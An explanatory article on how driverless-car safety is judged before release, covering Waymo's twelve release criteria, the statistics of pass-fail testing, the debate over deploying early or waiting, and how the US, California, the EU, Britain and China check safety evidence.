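If an assumption fails, the evidence that depends on it no longer supports the criterion. For example, if engineers change how the software predicts what a bus will do, the company has to show that the change doesn't matter or collect new evidence, because the test with 30,000 buses used the old software. Waymo's school-bus fault began with a change to its prediction software.

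The safety case can also fail even if every row in the table holds, because the table leaves out floods, roadworks and police officers. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a sufficiently complete list of hazards. Nobody can prove that a list is complete, but a company can track how often its cars meet unlisted hazards, and the safety case isn't ready if they keep meeting them.

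### Why a good average can't make up for a failed criterion

Suppose the taxis meet three of the criteria easily but illegally pass 1 school bus in 50. An average score across the four rows could still look excellent. But a quick answer from a remote helper does nothing for a child crossing in front of a bus, so the company needs a rule that treats each criterion separately:

$$\text{release only if } U_i \le T_i \text{ for every criterion } i$$

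Here $T_i$ is the highest failure rate the company will accept for criterion $i$, and $U_i$ is the highest rate still compatible with the evidence. Using $U_i$ instead of the observed rate prevents a company from meeting a criterion just because it hasn't tested much. If a car encounters ten school buses and passes none of them illegally, its observed failure rate is zero, but a true rate of 25% would still be compatible with that result.

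*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a two-stage version of this rule. The car first takes tests with prescribed behavior, and failing any of them ends the assessment. If it passes them all, further tests are used to assess how likely and how severe its failures are.

A pass alone also doesn't show how close the car came to failing. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other machines controlled by AI, recommends recording how far each result is from its limit. A system whose rate of unsafe actions rises from 0.3% to 0.9% still passes if the limit is 1%, but engineers have good reason to investigate before the next release.

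Requiring a car to pass every criterion often means rejecting a safe one. If a safe car has a 95% chance of passing each of twelve criteria, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all twelve is 0.95¹², or 54%. To raise that to 95%, the company needs to do enough testing to give a safe car a 99.6% chance of passing each one. When a car fails only one criterion, the sensible response is to collect more evidence on that criterion rather than dismiss the failure as bad luck, since strong results on the other eleven don't show whether it was.

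### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether its cars are safe enough. Six are mainly about driving: how well the car avoids collisions in tests, its predicted crash rate, whether it blocks traffic, whether it obeys traffic rules, how it behaves near pedestrians and cyclists, and its risk of severe crashes. The others cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verified requirements, software bugs, unresolved risks and monitoring after release.

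The managers responsible for each method report on the release, and a committee of senior staff recommends whether to approve it. A safety board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

Waymo doesn't apply the strict rule, though. In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion dominates the others and that managers weigh the results together qualitatively. They consider it impossible at present to combine such different risks into one number. They say that a single failing indicator seldom makes a risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked releases.

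Judgement is useful here because a strict rule would treat a missed target for blocking traffic, which may be trivial on quiet streets, like a missed target for hitting cyclists. But Waymo doesn't give its targets in the paper, so outsiders can't tell whether a good predicted crash rate has ever made up for poor compliance with traffic rules. Good results can also offset bad ones within a single criterion. In the collision tests, Waymo grades groups of scenarios, so a car can do worse than the reference driver in some scenarios and still pass the group.

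A criterion can fail to catch a fault. Waymo had a criterion for traffic rules when it published the paper in 2025, months before it released the software that drove past school buses. The target may have been too loose, or the tests may not have included the relevant kind of bus stop.

The safety board also decides how to introduce a release. It can exclude dense fog, limit the fleet's mileage in a particular city or start with a few cars. Suppose new software has an undetected fault that causes one serious crash per million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have about four such crashes in the first week. If only 2% of the cars had the software, the expected number would be 0.08, and the company might notice the fault before it caused a crash. Starting with a few cars reduces the total harm, but a passenger in one of them still faces the same risk per mile as in a full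 release.

A company that wants to launch also has a motive to collect favourable evidence. Staff who don't run the tests write Waymo's safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025, also checked how the company manages its safety case. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the process met industry guidance and an international standard. This audit, too, examined procedures and didn't measure how safely the cars drive.

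### Three standards for one car

Even a perfect process needs a threshold for what counts as safe enough, and developers don't agree on one. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that no participant reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria.

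A hypothetical case helps show what the main proposals would permit. Over a certain amount of driving, human drivers would injure 100 people, 90 in vehicles and 10 on foot. A driverless car covering the same streets would injure 50 people, 34 in vehicles and 16 on foot. That is half as many injuries overall, but 60% more among pedestrians.

The car easily meets the standard of doing better than the average driver, which engineers call a "positive risk balance". This standard is the easiest of the three to measure, but it treats all injuries as interchangeable, so the 56 people in vehicles who escape injury outweigh the 6 extra pedestrians who are hurt.

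"Absence of unreasonable risk" doesn't by itself settle whether the car is safe enough. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that in practice the acceptance criteria define what level of risk is unreasonable. The car passes if the only criterion is a limit on total injuries, but fails if pedestrians have a separate limit set at the human rate. Waymo assesses pedestrians and cyclists separately, so its process should at least reveal the higher risk to pedestrians, but its published guidelines don't say that the car would have to stay off the road.

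Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares the car with a "careful and competent" human driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this is already the legal benchmark for human driving. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the government must write safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and that their use makes British roads safer overall.

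The invented car meets the second aim. Whether it meets the first depends on how many people careful drivers would have injured on the same streets. If they would have injured 40, the car fails even though it halves the total. If they would have injured 60, including 5 pedestrians, the car is safer overall but injures more than three times as many pedestrians as they would. The first aim refers to "a level of safety", which could mean either the total or the car's performance in each kind of situation. The safety principles and the officials who apply them will have to settle which meaning to use.

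Measuring a careful driver is also difficult. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a mathematical model of one. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and Shum, 2026) cites two studies that found such models inaccurate or poorly suited to some operating domains, and says the models handle only one to three road users at a time. The paper proposes training a new model on millions of vehicle paths filmed by drones. That could describe human driving much better, but most drivers in the videos would be ordinary, so somebody would still have to decide which ones were careful.

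### Deploying early or waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known argument for a low safety threshold in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled what would happen if the United States allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

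Deploying cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers can save lives sooner. If 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of the driving, about 400 fewer people die each year. Waiting ten years for a better car would mean about 4,000 more deaths. Early deployment also gives companies more experience to learn from, so their cars may improve faster.

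But nobody can confirm before release that a car is 10% safer than human drivers. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used in 2016, a car with a death rate 10% below the human rate would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that its rate is lower. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need almost 250 years. Showing a lower rate of reported injuries would take about 725 million miles, which a large fleet could cover in three and a half years, but only after release. A regulator who meant to approve cars that were 10% safer could easily approve some that were 10% more dangerous. This makes the RAND argument much stronger for a car with a large apparent advantage than for one that is barely better than people.

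A different objection, associated with Koopman, is that a net benefit doesn't excuse harm the developer could have avoided. A surgeon who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend herself by pointing to the lives she has saved. On this view, a benefit to one group also doesn't justify moving the risk to another. Most of the people who benefit from the hypothetical car are in vehicles, while the additional pedestrians it injures never chose to ride in it.

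Supporters of early deployment can reply that delay also leads to injuries. If the company needs three months to fix how the car detects pedestrians, and human drivers injure 100 people in that time, keeping the car off the road spares 6 pedestrians but results in 50 more injuries overall. The people who would have avoided injury are just as real as those pedestrians, even though nobody can identify them.

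Safety technology has shifted risk from some people to others before. Early airbags saved thousands of people but killed some children and small adults. American regulators kept airbags but required safer designs. That history supports tolerating some transferred risk from self-driving cars for a while, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place.

Favarò and colleagues argue that a developer should use both overall statistics and behaviour in single events, rather than choose between them. This is right about what to measure, but it doesn't settle which should prevail when the two conflict, as they do for the invented car. People who disagree about whether one person's safety can make up for another's injury may never agree on that.

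The company can often avoid the choice by limiting where and when the car drives. If most of the extra pedestrian injuries happen after dark near bars, the car could stay off those streets at night until engineers fix the fault. It would keep much of its benefit, and the company could no longer use the injuries prevented elsewhere as a reason to leave the fault alone. The case for early deployment is strong only when the remaining risk is hard to reduce with a fix or a restriction.

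### Who checks the evidence

The company makes the first judgement everywhere, but governments differ in how much they check before the public is exposed:

| Jurisdiction | Check before driverless service | Main check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The maker certifies its own vehicle | Defect investigations and recalls |
| California | The state reviews test miles and a safety case | Incident reports, restrictions and suspensions |
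| European Union | An approval authority assesses documents and tests | Reports from the maker and withdrawal of approval |
| Great Britain, once the Act is fully in force | The government applies its safety principles | Annual review of the fleet's performance |
| China | Ministries approve car models and cities license taxi services | Local limits on where and how the cars run |

American federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but they include no test of whether software can drive. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Under this approach, a good car faces few obstacles, but evidence of a defect usually comes from incidents on public roads. Companies may also send NHTSA a voluntary safety assessment. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the agency neither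 approves nor comments on these documents, most of which have been high-level descriptions.

California finalised stricter rules on 28 April 2026. A company must submit a safety case covering hardware, software, AI, cybersecurity and operations, and the Department of Motor Vehicles may ask outside experts to help review it. Before offering commercial service with ordinary cars, the company must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one.

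Those miles prove very little by themselves. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that a car crashes less than 60 times per million miles. Human drivers have about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to IIHS figures. The mileage can reveal that a car is very dangerous, but nearly all the evidence that it is safe has to come from the safety case.

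It is unclear how the DMV will judge that evidence. The law firm Covington says the department must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", and that the rules don't define the term. In the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, however, the clause Covington cites has the manufacturer certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. The department still has to approve the permit, but neither version gives a crash rate or any other limit that a company must meet.

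After approving a fleet, California's DMV can restrict its size, where and how fast it drives, or the weather it drives in, instead of suspending it completely, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A partial restriction suits a car that fails one criterion, and November's freeway order left Waymo's city service running. California's utilities regulator separately checks passenger safety. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* asks that regulator to approve an updated plan for a larger operating domain that the DMV had already accepted.

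Europe uses type approval, in which an authority has to approve a design before the maker can sell it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles and UN Regulation 157 both require an absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation suggests a possible limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 250 million miles at an average of 25 mph. A maker would need 750 million miles without a death to show directly that its cars meet that limit, so the authority has to rely on simulations, track tests and the maker's reasoning. In January 2026, a UN expert group agreed on the text of a broader regulation on automated driving, which combines a safety case with an audit, tests and monitoring on the road.

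Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 but hasn't finished the rules. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full system by late 2027. The principles will also guide a yearly review of how authorised fleets perform, which could show if a car has become less safe after an update.

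China is approving automated driving gradually. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars, one from Changan for particular roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one from BAIC for particular roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Cities license robotaxis separately, usually requiring a safety driver at first. Such narrow permits limit the harm from a bad decision, but outsiders see little of the evidence behind them.

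A regulator that mainly reads a company's documents relies on the company to have looked for the right failures. Liu and colleagues argue that outside testers should examine the car's behaviour directly, and say that no such systematic programme exists. Testers could put every company's car through the same traffic conflicts, which the companies wouldn't see in advance. They could check for themselves, for example, whether a car stops for a school bus. Regulators would still need the safety case, because a driving test won't show whether remote helpers can cope with a power cut.
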